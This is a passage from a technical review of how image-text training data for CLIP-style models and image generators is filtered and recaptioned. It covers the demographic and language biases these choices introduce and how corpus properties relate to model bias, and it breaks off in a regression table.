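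Taylor and colleagues propose separate measures rather than a better universal score. Each would describe one property, such as photorealism, and users would choose which properties they want. Another option is a model that learns an individual's taste from a few examples. Goree, Khoo and Crandall recommend caution here too, because they found in *Correct for Whom?* that such personalised predictions represent some users' preferences much better than others'. A developer can also commit openly to one taste, as Krea and Black Forest Labs did with a model they call "opinionated", which Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* presents as a way to avoid the oversaturated "AI look". All of these approaches make it harder to declare one generator the best, so Taylor and colleagues think companies have little incentive to adopt them.

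Separate measures would also make the wording of captions matter more. Wang and colleagues found that CLIP has trouble with photographers' terms such as "long exposure", "rule of thirds" and "shallow DOF" (depth of field), and they suggest training it on image-text pairs that include such terms. A shop has no reason to use these terms in its alt text, but photographers use them when discussing each other's work. *VILA* identifies photographic styles using phrases such as "nice shallow dof".

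## Keeping only the pairs that CLIP already matches

Many scraped captions have little to do with their pictures. Before LAION scored its pictures for beauty, it used OpenAI's CLIP to rate how well each caption matched its picture and kept only the pairs with high scores, which removed most of the raw data. Many builders of public datasets use this step, known as CLIP filtering. It makes training far more efficient, but a new model then learns mostly from captions that an older model could already match.

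### A threshold on the CLIP score

The software computes each pair's CLIP score from the two embeddings and keeps the pair only if the score is above a threshold.

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) compare the thresholds in *Who's in and who's out?*. LAION used 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for LAION-2B. DataComp's CLIP filter keeps the top 30 percent of pairs, which puts the threshold at 0.281 with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 model and at 0.243 with its larger ViT-L/14. The method is still used, for example in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), where the top 30 percent by CLIP score is the baseline that an AI agent has to beat when it selects training data.

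CLIP's training only requires the right caption to score higher than the wrong ones, so a score of 0.3 can indicate a match even though the scale goes up to 1. Small differences matter because the training loss multiplies the similarity by as much as 100. The ideal scaled score is the logarithm of how much the picture raises the caption's likelihood, so at the maximum scale, a difference of 0.02 in similarity changes that gain in likelihood by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. LAION-2B's threshold is 0.02 lower than LAION-400M's, so at that scale it admits pairs with about a seventh of the gain that LAION-400M required.

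These likelihoods are only CLIP's estimates. A file name gets a low score because it doesn't describe the picture, but a correct caption also gets a low score if CLIP never learned the word. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "kiji", the national bird of Japan, which is missing from the English pairs with the best CLIP scores. The filter can also keep pairs it should drop, since a caption printed in the picture tends to score well even if the picture shows nothing else. The next model is therefore trained mostly on what CLIP had already learned.

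### More accuracy from the same amount of training

In the T-MARS tests, keeping the pairs with the highest CLIP scores from DataComp's pool of 128 million raised ImageNet accuracy by about ten points without any extra training examples. Part of the benefit may come simply from removing vague captions. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* describes a filter that measures how much a caption narrows down the pictures it could belong to, without checking the picture it came with. Keeping a quarter of the pairs this way raised ImageNet accuracy by 5 to 8 points over no filtering, though filtering by CLIP score did at least as well.

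Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023), in *Data Filtering Networks*, trained small CLIP models specifically to filter data. The best kept the top 15 percent of DataComp's 12.8 billion pairs. With the same number of training examples, a ViT-L/14 trained on this selection reached 81.4 percent on ImageNet, about two points more than one trained on DataComp's own selection and eight more than one trained on LAION-2B. It also beat a much larger model trained on LAION-2B with 16 times the compute.

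A more accurate CLIP model is not necessarily a better filter, so each generation of models won't necessarily choose better data for the next. Fang and colleagues filtered the same pool with various CLIP models, trained a new model on each selection, and found no correlation between the filter's accuracy on ImageNet and the new model's. One model filtered as well as OpenAI's even though its own accuracy was about 30 percent lower. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) similarly reports that EVA02-CLIP-bigE-14-plus classifies pictures more accurately than OpenAI's ViT-L/14 but did not filter better.

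The quality of the filter's training data mattered more. Fang and colleagues trained filters on 10 million pairs from CC12M, then gradually replaced those pairs with unfiltered ones from the web. The filters' own accuracy fell steadily, but their usefulness as filters dropped sharply as soon as a small share of the pairs was unfiltered. Perhaps a model that trains on mismatched pairs learns to give such pairs decent scores.

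For their best filter, Fang and colleagues started from OpenAI's CLIP weights and trained on 357 million pairs whose captions people had checked. They then trained it further on ImageNet, COCO and Flickr30k, which is another set of carefully captioned photographs. In a test on 1.28 billion pairs, this last step raised the ImageNet accuracy of the model trained on the filtered pairs from 62.4 to 67.8 percent, but raised its average over DataComp's 38 tests only from 55.0 to 56.0. Much of the improvement on ImageNet probably came from selecting pairs that resemble ImageNet. They judged filters by the accuracy of the resulting models, which gives little information about whose pictures the filters removed.

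### Whose pairs the filter removes

Hong and colleagues applied DataComp's filter, using ViT-L/14, to 12.8 million pairs. They compared groups by pass rate, the share of a group's pairs that the filter keeps. The overall pass rate was set at 30 percent.

The data contain almost no information about who is in the pictures, so the team had to infer it:

- **From captions,** they searched for words such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "women", and used software to detect the language.
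- **From pictures,** they ran Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 images and studied the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. They also compared the CLIP embeddings of these faces with those of 597 people who had stated their own gender and race.
- **From websites,** they used the country in the web address and the location of the server.

If a group makes up a share $s$ of the pairs before filtering, its share afterwards is

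$$s'=s\times\frac{r_g}{r}$$

where $r_g$ is the group's pass rate and $r$ is the overall pass rate. Hong and colleagues speak of *exclusion amplification* when a group that is already underrepresented also has a lower pass rate, so that its share shrinks further.

For example, Amazon's software labelled 42.1 percent more faces male than female before filtering and 63.9 percent more afterwards. The pass rates differed by 3.8 percentage points, which is a lot when both are below 30 percent. In the comparison with the 597 faces, the pass rates were 28 percent for men and 25 percent for women, a slightly smaller difference.

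Among children and teenagers, girls were more common than boys, and a larger share of them passed the filter. Above the age of 20, the pattern reversed, with men more common than women and more likely to pass.

Of the captions that mention "woman" or "women", 61 percent passed, twice the overall rate. This may be mostly because they are in English and describe something visible. Captions containing "queen", "girl" or "valentines" passed more often when they also had words for women, while those containing "technology" or "career" passed more often when they also had words for men.

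Words for LGBTQ+ people had much lower pass rates than the other identity words. Part of the reason may be that CLIP has little to match when a caption says someone is bisexual, because photographs seldom show this. That can't fully explain the gap, since photographs seldom show that someone is Christian either.

Race doesn't fit the pattern of exclusion amplification. Faces labelled Asian had the lowest pass rate, but White faces, which made up 66.8 percent of the total, had the second lowest. Black faces passed most often (35 percent for men and 29 percent for women). These labels come from CLIP's own embeddings, and when tested on faces of known race, the method labelled only 65 percent of Latina women correctly.

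Language has a larger effect. English captions made up 35.5 percent of the sample and passed 48 percent of the time. By the formula above, filtering raises their share to about 57 percent, and the combined pass rate for all other languages is only about 20 percent. Rarer languages tended to have lower pass rates. Pairs from non-Western websites also passed less often, whether the team located the sites by web address or by server. Among English captions alone, the gap between Western and non-Western sites was smaller and some non-Western places did well, so language accounts for much of the overall gap.

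### Stock photos and explicit captions

Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 percentage points above the next category. Online shops, popular American and British news sites, and Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell worksheets, also had high pass rates. Much of this material is copyrighted, and its owners make a living by selling it. Filtering therefore increases the share of commercial work in the training data, which Hong and colleagues think could matter in copyright lawsuits.

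But a good filter may also pass a high share of stock photos. Customers of these sites find pictures by searching the text, so the sites have good reason to describe what is visible. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that differences in captioning habits could also explain some of the gaps between groups of people. Their audit shows that pass rates differ, but not that replacing the person in a picture, with everything else the same, would change the score.

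The team also found sexually explicit text that DataComp's earlier content filter had missed. Of about 400,000 pairs from websites that Cloudflare, an internet security company, had categorized, 4,104 came from sites listed for content such as pornography or violence, and 211 had sexually explicit captions. CLIP filtering removed 200 of the 211, leaving 11. At that rate, about 350,000 explicit captions would remain from DataComp's full pool of 12.8 billion pairs, though with only 11 cases the true number could easily be half or nearly double that.

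Some of the 211 captions contained words such as "teen" and "schoolgirl", and the team chose not to look at those pictures. LAION had already taken LAION-5B offline in December 2023, after an audit found images of child sexual abuse in it. Filtering by CLIP score can't reliably remove such material, because an explicit picture with an accurate caption gets a high score.

### English captions only

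Many developers also drop every caption that isn't in English, as OpenAI and Google did for CLIP and ALIGN. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, tested what this rule does by training SigLIP models on Google's WebLI data. Some trained on English pairs only, some on pairs in all languages, and some on the same worldwide pairs with the captions translated into English. Each model saw 10 billion examples, and the team trained three models of each kind. These are the average accuracies in percent:

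| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks worldwide | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Common objects in six regions (GeoDE) | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Finding the caption for a COCO picture | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |

The English-only model misclassified the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto. Its accuracy on photographs of household objects was 29.9 percent for households in the lowest income group and 62.4 percent for those in the highest. Training on translated worldwide data narrowed that gap from 32.5 points to 27.4.

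The last two columns come closest to testing the effect of captions alone, because the pictures are the same. Translation improved landmark recognition by 3.3 points, presumably because the test used English names. Language can't explain everything, though, because the English-only encoder had also picked up less information about places. When Pouget and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the vision encoder's output to guess which country a GeoDE photograph came from, with up to 25 examples per country, accuracy was 23.2 percent for the English-only model and 37.1 percent for the one trained on all languages.

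A developer who looks only at ImageNet and COCO, whose photographs come mostly from a few Western countries, would conclude that the English rule helps. Splitting training time equally between English and translated worldwide data avoided most of the loss, producing 48.3 percent on landmarks and 69.7 percent on ImageNet. The advantages of worldwide data also remained when Pouget and colleagues used a similarity filter trained on many languages to remove about 60 percent of the pairs, so filtering by match doesn't require filtering for English.

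### Translating captions before filtering

Nguyen and colleagues looked at how the two kinds of filtering interact. They started with DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs, about a third of which have English captions, and scored it with a public filter from Fang and colleagues' project. English pairs dominated the top scores. The team then translated every caption into English and scored the pool again, and this time pairs that had started out in other languages were in the majority. They trained a ViT-B/32 on each selection for the same number of steps:

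| Training pairs | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| English captions only, filtered | 28.3 | 66.6 | 32.7 |
| All captions, filtered | 31.6 | 68.8 | 35.0 |
| The same pairs, translated after filtering | 30.4 | 66.8 | 33.1 |
| All captions, translated before filtering | 32.9 | 70.9 | 35.9 |
| Second and fourth selections combined | 33.6 | 72.5 | 36.1 |

Translating captions before filtering improved the model, but translating them after filtering made it worse, probably because machine translation garbles short, ungrammatical web text. The gain must therefore come from the filter selecting different pairs, and only about two thirds of the pictures were the same in both selections. When the top 30 percent of pairs were selected after translation instead of before, accuracy on GeoDE was higher in every region, with the largest gain in Africa (5.5 points).

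Foreign captions raised ImageNet accuracy here but lowered it in Pouget and colleagues' experiment. The amount of data may explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues' English-only selection held 16 million pairs, so the model trained on each one about eight times, and adding foreign pairs gave it new examples. In a collection as large as WebLI, English pairs are plentiful, and foreign ones take up training time that could have gone to pictures more like ImageNet's.

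### Selecting by word list

MetaCLIP's builders chose pairs without using a CLIP score at all. Meta FAIR's *Meta CLIP 2* (2025), from Meta's AI research laboratory, explains the method and extends it to other languages. The original version follows OpenAI's recipe for CLIP, keeping only captions that contain an entry from a list based on Wikipedia and WordNet and limiting how often common entries appear. If $n_e$ captions contain entry $e$ and the limit is $t$, the probability of keeping a pair is

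$$P(\text{keep})=1-\prod_{e}\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{t}{n_e}\right)\right)$$

where the product runs over all the entries in its caption. Suppose that $t$ is 20,000, as in the version with 400 million pairs. A caption whose only entry is a word with 2 million matches has a 1 percent chance of staying. If it also names a building with 5,000 matches, it stays for certain. *The Benefits of Balance* (2024) describes this as resampling the data so that the concepts become closer to equally common.

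This method filters pairs by their captions alone. A photograph captioned "Taipei 101" passes even if no earlier model would recognise the skyscraper, but so does a picture of something else with the same caption. The list is also biased toward what people write about on Wikipedia. The original MetaCLIP accepted only English captions, which Meta FAIR says meant discarding 60 percent of the web.

Selection by score has produced the stronger models on standard tests. A ViT-H/14 trained on Fang and colleagues' largest selection reached 83.4 percent on ImageNet, compared with 80.5 percent for one trained on MetaCLIP's data. But the higher-scoring model trained on three times as many examples, and the filter that chose its data had been trained on ImageNet.

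For the worldwide version, Meta FAIR built word lists for 329 languages. A single limit for all of them would have let common words dominate in languages with less text, so the team set a limit for each one that leaves 6 percent of matches to rare concepts, the same share as in English. In a test with a small model, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 61.1 to 64.7 percent, still below the 67.5 of an English-only model. The results for the large ViT-H/14 were better:

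| Training captions | Examples seen | ImageNet | Landmarks | Dollar Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 13 billion | 80.4 | 52.8 | 37.2 |
| Worldwide | 13 billion | 79.5 | 65.8 | 37.2 |
| Worldwide | 29 billion | 81.3 | 69.0 | 37.9 |

Meta FAIR concludes that training on English and other languages together improves results for both once the model is big enough and trains for longer. The ImageNet result is weak support for this, because the English-only model didn't get the longer training. The landmark result is much stronger support, because with equal training, adding worldwide captions raised the landmark score by 13 points and lowered the ImageNet score by less than one. Scores on household objects hardly improved, perhaps because English captions already mention plenty of stoves and beds, whereas the name of a local landmark may appear mainly in local captions.

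### From one generation of models to the next

If each model filters the data for the next, the same people and places could become rarer each time. There is good evidence for some steps in this loop. Hong and colleagues showed that CLIP filtering changes which groups appear in the data, and the training experiments showed that the choice of pairs changes what a model can recognise. Hong and colleagues also argue that models trained on the filtered data will work less well for the groups it excludes, but they didn't train any models to check.

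Exclusion also doesn't automatically build up from one dataset to the next. LAION and DataComp each started from a fresh part of the raw web and filtered it with OpenAI's original CLIP. If a group's pass rate were 90 percent of the average, the group would keep 90 percent of its share each time. Filtering the same collection five times at that rate would instead leave the group with 59 percent of its original share. With fresh data each time, the loss would grow only if later filters were more biased.

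Later filters still benefit from OpenAI's CLIP. Starting Fang and colleagues' filter from CLIP's weights instead of random ones raised the average score of models trained on the data the filter selected from 54.8 to 56.0 percent. *Filter Like You Test* (2025), which reproduces their method with public data, reports that OpenAI's weights also raised the filter's own accuracy on ImageNet from 28.1 to 29.7 percent. Neither comparison shows whether the filter also inherited CLIP's preferences about people.

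Developers can also filter pairs without OpenAI's model. Fang and colleagues trained a filter on three smaller collections, including 15 million pairs from the stock photo company Shutterstock. They used it to filter a pool of 128 million pairs, and a model trained on the pairs it kept reached 30.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 28.5 percent when OpenAI's CLIP did the filtering. Their filter might well favour stock photos even more strongly than CLIP does, but they didn't measure that.

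A direct test would be to train a model on filtered pairs, use it to filter the raw pool again, and record every group's pass rate over several rounds. Hong and colleagues have published their auditing code, and DataComp's pool is public. However, the pool is shrinking because it consists of links to pictures on other people's websites. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* could recover only 8.77 million of the 12.8 million pairs in the pool's smallest version.

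## Replacing scraped captions with written ones

CLIP filtering discards a picture when its caption is poor, even if the picture is fine. Recaptioning keeps the picture and uses a captioner, a model that describes images in words, to write a new caption. Developers can replace the alt text with this caption or train on both. What training rewards then depends less on the habits of web authors and more on the developer's prompt, the captioner and the captioner's training data.

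### One bathtub, three captions

In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues describe how OpenAI recaptioned the training images for DALL-E 3, its 2023 image generator. Their first captioner learned from ordinary web pairs and was as reluctant to mention details as web authors are. They therefore fine-tuned it on a small set of captions that describe only the main subject. They also made a second version, fine-tuned on long captions that cover the background, colours, style and printed words. One of their examples is a photograph of a bathtub:

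| Caption | Text | What it rewards a contrastive model for detecting |
|---|---|---|
| Alt text | "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk" | Anything typical of this shop's pictures, such as bathroom fittings |
| Short machine caption | "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor" | The bathtub, its colour and style, the floor |
| Long machine caption | "this luxurious bathroom features a modern freestanding bathtub in a crisp white finish", then four more sentences | Also a wooden wall, three hanging lamps above the tub, a window, a potted plant, and whatever tends to go with "luxurious" and "relaxing" |

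The machine captions mention a bathtub that the alt text leaves out, but they omit the shop's name, which the alt text gives. The long caption also includes a number and a position, which web authors rarely provide. A contrastive model can ignore most of these details because it needs only enough to find the matching picture, while an image generator can use more of them because it has to draw the whole scene.

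### Rescuing discarded pictures

Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*, recaptioned DataComp's pools with BLIP2, a public captioner. They then trained CLIP models with the same amount of computing for each selection. Accuracy is in percent:

| Training text | ImageNet, 128 million pairs | Average of 38 tests | ImageNet, 1.28 billion pairs | Average of 38 tests |
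|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web captions, all pictures | 17.6 | 25.8 | 45.9 | 43.7 |
| BLIP2 captions, all pictures | 28.1 | 35.7 | 48.7 | 50.5 |
| Web captions, best-matching 30% | 27.3 | 32.8 | 57.8 | 52.9 |
| The same 30%, plus BLIP2 captions that match the other pictures well enough | 31.7 | 36.8 | 59.8 | 55.1 |

In the smaller pool, recaptioning everything worked slightly better than filtering. In the larger pool, filtering did much better on ImageNet, though combining the two worked best in both pools. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that BLIP2's captions are too repetitive to work as well as web captions when the collection is larger. As their samples grew, the number of different nouns and three-word phrases rose more slowly in machine captions than in scraped ones.

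One of their comparisons changes only the text. For the 30 percent of pictures in the smaller pool whose web captions matched them best, they replaced the web captions with BLIP2's. This is a hard test for machine captions because the captions they replaced were the best in the pool. ImageNet accuracy fell from 27.3 to 26.1 percent, but the average over all tests rose from 32.8 to 34.6. The model also became more than 1.5 times as good at matching pictures with descriptions.

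A captioner that agrees better with human descriptions can still produce worse training text. Fine-tuning BLIP2 on COCO raised its score on a standard captioning test from 80.6 to 119.7, but the ImageNet accuracy of a CLIP model trained on its captions fell from 28.1 to 22.7 percent. Reduced variety probably explains this drop too. A million captions from the fine-tuned version contained 1.97 million different three-word phrases, compared with 2.72 million before fine-tuning.

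### How much machine text to use

In 2023, Betker and colleagues found that image generators did best when machine-written captions replaced nearly all of the web captions in their training data. They trained generators on the same pictures with different captions and used CLIP scores to measure how well the generated images matched their prompts. Models trained on 95 percent machine captions did slightly better than one trained on web captions when the prompts were web captions, and much better when the prompts were long descriptions. A model trained on 65 percent machine captions fell so far behind that the team dropped it midway. DALL-E 3 was trained on 95 percent machine captions.

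Such a generator works best with prompts that resemble its training captions, so OpenAI had GPT-4 expand users' short requests. On a set of difficult prompts, this raised the share of images judged correct from 70.4 to 81.0 percent.

For CLIP, replacing so much of the text is a bad idea. Li, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, recaptioned about 1.3 billion DataComp images and called the result Recap-DataComp-1B. The average caption grew from about 10 words to 49. During training, the software picked either the web caption or the new one at random each time a picture came up:

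| Share of web captions | ImageNet | Finding the caption for a COCO picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0 | 53.0 |
| 10% | 58.4 | 60.9 |
| 20% | 62.5 | 61.7 |
| 50% | 67.2 | 61.9 |
| 80% | 69.2 | 61.5 |
| 100% | 69.7 | 57.3 |

Restoring just a tenth of the web captions recovered two thirds of the lost ImageNet accuracy. The contrastive loss helps to explain why. Let $\alpha$ be the share of web captions, and let $q(t\mid v)$ and $q(t)$ be the probabilities of a text among web captions alone, with and without knowing the picture. For a text that only a web author would write, the ideal score (leaving out its constant) is

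$$\log\frac{\alpha\,q(t\mid v)}{\alpha\,q(t)}=\log\frac{q(t\mid v)}{q(t)}$$

Mixing in machine captions, in any proportion, doesn't change what an ideal model would learn from the web captions. A real model, however, trains on fewer web captions and has to use some of its capacity on the machine captions.

Studies disagree about the best mix of alt text and machine captions. Lai, Saveris and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisit Large-Scale Image-Caption Data in Pre-training Multimodal Foundation Models* that CLIP did best with 40 to 50 percent alt text and the rest short machine captions. In *Altogether*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) settled on only 15 percent machine captions for CLIP, but up to 100 percent for an image generator. The captioners, caption lengths and tests all differed, so there's little reason to expect one correct figure.

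### Names that only the page's author knew

Recap-DataComp-1B replaced the web caption "Western Kingbird" with a description of "a small, gray and yellow bird". "Moyie BC railway" became a yellow train beside a body of water, and the name of a Florida beach became "a bustling beach scene". The new caption for a café kept its name because it was on the sign. Brand names are presumably also kept if they are printed on the product and lost if they appeared only in the shop's alt text.

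Lost names only partly explain CLIP's poor ImageNet results. Zero-shot classification uses short labels, and a text encoder trained only on paragraphs may handle them badly. In Lai and colleagues' tests on 300 million images, accuracy was 65.7 percent with alt text, 49.1 percent with short machine captions and 27.3 percent with longer ones. Li and colleagues also restored the names by joining each web caption to its new description, but the model trained this way reached only 43.3 percent.

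The vision encoder had lost much less than these scores suggest. Lai and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of the encoder behind the 27.3 percent result, and the classifier reached 75.7 percent, compared with 78.3 percent when they used the encoder trained on alt text. The encoder could still tell ImageNet's categories apart, but the model had trouble matching them to their names.

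Xu and colleagues, mostly at Meta, tried to keep the names by editing alt text instead of discarding it. They argue that whoever posts a picture is probably the best available expert on it and may know that the animal is an iguana, where a paid annotator would write "lizard". Their annotators corrected and extended the alt text of about 23,000 images over two rounds. The team then trained a captioner to do the same, given a picture and its alt text, and ran it on 5 billion images. They also ran it without the alt text. These are the accuracies of CLIP models trained on each kind of caption:

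| Training text | ImageNet | Birds | Aircraft | Flowers | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine captions from the picture alone | 39.8 | 14.8 | 4.9 | 30.4 | 71.9 |
| Machine captions from the picture and alt text | 52.8 | 47.7 | 14.7 | 50.6 | 62.9 |
| Alt text | 68.1 | 66.5 | 27.9 | 72.0 | 25.1 |
| 85% alt text, 15% edited captions | 68.2 | 67.0 | 25.6 | 71.2 | 36.7 |

The first two rows are strong evidence that names matter, because they use the same pictures and both sets of captions are long. Letting the captioner read the alt text more than tripled accuracy on birds. But edited captions alone did worse than plain alt text on everything in the table except digits. Xu and colleagues think their captioner, which has a fairly small language model, was too small to carry over everything in the alt text.

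Without alt text, the captioner labelled a great gray owl as a northern saw-whet owl. For training, this is worse than "a bird", because it pairs a real species name with the wrong animal. When the alt text gave the right name, the captioner used it, and when the alt text mentioned a dog that wasn't in the picture, the captioner left it out. Bad alt text still made some captions worse. On 500 test images, the average CLIP score (multiplied by 100) was 32.4 without alt text, 33.3 with the right alt text and 29.4 with alt text from another picture chosen at random.

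### What the new captions inherit

A captioner trained on alt text can reproduce alt text's worst faults. In Nguyen and colleagues' examples, BLIP2 captioned a picture of a house with a pool as "3344 sw 7th st, palm beach", and another captioner described a group of people with what looks like the file name of a wedding photo.

Even a captioner that writes fluently passes its weaknesses on to the model trained on its captions. DALL-E 3 was unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of", which Betker and colleagues attributed to the captioner's own unreliability in stating positions. The captioner also made up species for botanical drawings, even when the right name was printed on the page, and DALL-E 3 was correspondingly poor at drawing particular species. Betker and colleagues kept 5 percent of the original captions partly to guard against captioner habits that are hard to spot, such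 as always ending with a full stop or beginning with "a".

New captions can also supply information that the old ones left out. Li and colleagues' mid-sized model improved from 57.1 to 66.4 percent on the test of telling a black jacket and blue sky from a blue jacket and black sky when a fifth of the web captions were replaced. The pictures and the contrastive loss stayed the same, so this is good evidence, from real photographs, that ordinary web captions are part of the problem.

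### The first sentence gives the answer away

Long captions tend to start with a summary. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in descriptions by both people and models. Captions they quote from two of the datasets both open with "This image captures", one describing a serene moment at a zoo and the other a lively street market.

In one test, Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on long machine-written captions, had to find the right picture for each description in DOCCI, a set of detailed captions. Swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered accuracy by 9.7 points, and deleting the first lowered it by 17.1. Some loss is reasonable when the opening summary is deleted, because that removes information, but the swap removes none and a human reader would hardly notice it.

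The models relied on the start of a caption even before they were trained on long ones. Lavoie and colleagues also took four models trained mostly on single-sentence captions and added copies of "This is a photo." before the first two sentences of each description. All four got worse, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 much worse, even though the informative text still fitted within their limits. Fine-tuning on longer captions then created little pressure to use the later text, because the opening summary was usually enough to identify the picture. In Long-CLIP, a picture's average similarity to the summary alone (0.320) was higher than to the whole caption (0.308).

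Their remedy, DeBias-CLIP, changes only how training uses the existing captions. Long-CLIP trains on each full caption and, separately, on its first sentence, the summary. DeBias-CLIP replaces that sentence with a random selection of the later ones and adds blank padding in front so that the model also trains on later positions. With these changes, moving the summary led to a loss of 3.5 points, down from 9.7. In a step-by-step test, just leaving the summary out of the shorter caption raised accuracy on DOCCI from 75.2 to 80.9 percent. The problem remains, though, since a version built on SigLIP 2 still lost 6.5 points when the summary moved.

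### Recaptioning in recent encoders

By 2025, developers were releasing models trained on both web and machine captions. *CLIPS* (2024) had found that short machine captions worked much better than full-length ones for contrastive training, so it gave the text encoder only part of each machine caption and added a second task, predicting the full caption from the picture and its web text. OpenVision, a family of public vision encoders, combined the same kind of task with a contrastive loss on web and machine captions, according to *OpenVision 2* (2025). Processing two captions per image made training compute-intensive, which was one reason the developers revised the method for the second version.

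*MobileCLIP2* (2025) describes small, fast encoders trained partly on machine-written captions. The captioners first train on web image-caption pairs chosen by a filtering network and then on several high-quality caption datasets, which makes their captions more varied. Combining captions from several captioners improved results further.

Apple's *MANZANO* (2025) both interprets and generates images, and it uses different text for each task. It learns to interpret images from 2.3 billion image-text pairs from a mixture of sources, including ordinary web collections. It learns to generate them from a billion images with captions from several captioners, and then from a smaller set with new captions of 20 to 128 tokens.

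Other work tries to make the captions more accurate. *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trains a captioner to write accurate captions rather than ones with invented details, and trains it further to add knowledge. The paper reports that 100 million of these captions worked significantly better than the original alt text for training a model that answers questions about images.

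### Is a written specification easier to inspect?

*Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (2024) publishes the prompt used to generate its billion captions. The prompt includes the page's title and alt text, instructions to keep any brand name and write a concise description, and the warning "DO NOT make things up". It also instructs the captioner to leave out anything it can't tell with certainty. That rule should reduce errors, but it also reproduces one cause of reporting bias, since web authors leave out what they can't be sure of too.

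Developers can also change one line of a prompt and recaption the same pictures, whereas they can't change how web authors write captions. The same paper includes smaller sets of captions made with and without the alt text and title for this kind of comparison.

But the prompt leaves most of the specification to the captioner's training. Li and colleagues asked only for a detailed caption that was "as descriptive as possible", without saying whether to name a species, count the chairs or mention someone's race. Their captioner also receives its pictures through OpenAI's CLIP, so a detail missing from CLIP's output can appear in the new caption only as a guess. When the captioner is a commercial model, outsiders can't examine its training data, a drawback also noted on Meta's page for Altogether, *Meta CLIP 1.2* (2024). The prompt is easier to inspect than the web's conventions, but anyone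 who wants to know which details training on the captions rewards still has to count what is in them.

### The effect on social bias

Nguyen and colleagues did measure one effect on bias, in an appendix they describe as preliminary. They had three CLIP models label the gender of faces from FairFace. The table gives the percentage labelled correctly for some of the groups:

| Faces | Web captions | BLIP2 captions | Both |
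|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 20.3 | 36.9 | 32.9 |
| White women | 47.1 | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| East Asian women | 56.8 | 78.4 | 81.9 |
| Black men | 93.0 | 87.2 | 90.5 |
| White men | 88.8 | 73.7 | 75.0 |

The model trained on web captions labelled most women as men. BLIP2's captions reduced this error in every racial group, and the paper presents the result as an improvement for women. But the gap between White and Black women widened from 26.8 points with web captions to 33.9 with BLIP2's captions and 41.9 with both.

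The models trained on different selections of pictures, so the new captions may not fully explain why some results improved and others worsened. The test also covered whether models label gender correctly, but not whether they link a group with crime or low-status jobs. Recap-DataComp-1B would allow a better test because it has an old and a new caption for every picture. Researchers could train one model on each set of captions and compare which occupations and crime words the two models associate with women, men and different racial groups.

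## Which properties of a caption corpus predict harm

Retraining a model on two different sets of captions is expensive, so much of the research on harm compares existing models. OpenCLIP's public collection has nearly 200 models trained on about two dozen corpora, enough to look for corpus properties that correlate with model bias.

A property of a corpus predicts harm if knowing it helps us guess which models will behave badly. It causes harm only if changing it alone changes the behaviour. Comparing existing models can show that a property predicts harm but rarely that it causes harm, because corpora with different captions also differ in their pictures, size and filters, and developers trained the models for different lengths of time. Models that share a corpus also aren't independent evidence about corpora, so 100 models trained on 20 corpora provide closer to 20 cases than 100.

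### Embedding association tests

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of social associations in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. They tested 131 CLIP models, spanning 55 architectures and 26 training datasets, for "intrinsic" bias, which is bias in the embeddings themselves rather than in applications that use them.

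Their tool, the embedding association test, checks whether one group of things sits closer to pleasant words or pictures than another group does. For each item $w$, such as a picture of a flower, it computes

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

where $A$ is a set of pleasant items and $B$ a set of unpleasant ones. It then compares two groups of items, $X$ and $Y$:

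$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{sd}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

Suppose $s$ is 0.04 and 0.06 for two flowers, and −0.01 and 0.01 for two insects. The average is 0.05 for the flowers and 0 for the insects, the standard deviation of all four numbers is about 0.027, and $d$ is about 1.9. The maximum $d$ is 2 when it is calculated this way for groups of equal size. Because $d$ measures how cleanly the groups separate, a tiny difference in similarity can give a high value if it is very consistent.

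The 26 tests compare flowers with insects, musical instruments with weapons, European Americans with African Americans, women with men, and young people with old. They use pictures, text or one of each. A positive $d$ means that the model's association matches one documented in people, which for gender means that women are closer to the pleasant items. Of the 3,406 results, 79 percent were positive. The average was about 1.3 for flowers and 1.5 for instruments, but only 0.25 for race, 0.36 for gender and almost zero for age. (The 25 unpleasant pictures include two of Ku Klux Klan rallies, which could distort the race tests that use them.)

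### Is better filtering worse for bias?

Ghate and colleagues then fitted a regression to predict $d$ from the dataset, the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of training pairs. They grouped related datasets into families and compared each family with CC12M, which they expected to produce the least bias:

| Dataset family | Increase in $d$ over CC12M | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
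| DFN, chosen by data filtering networks | 0.608 | 0.380 to 0.835 |
| CommonPool, DataComp's pool | 0.399 | 0.191 to 0.608 |
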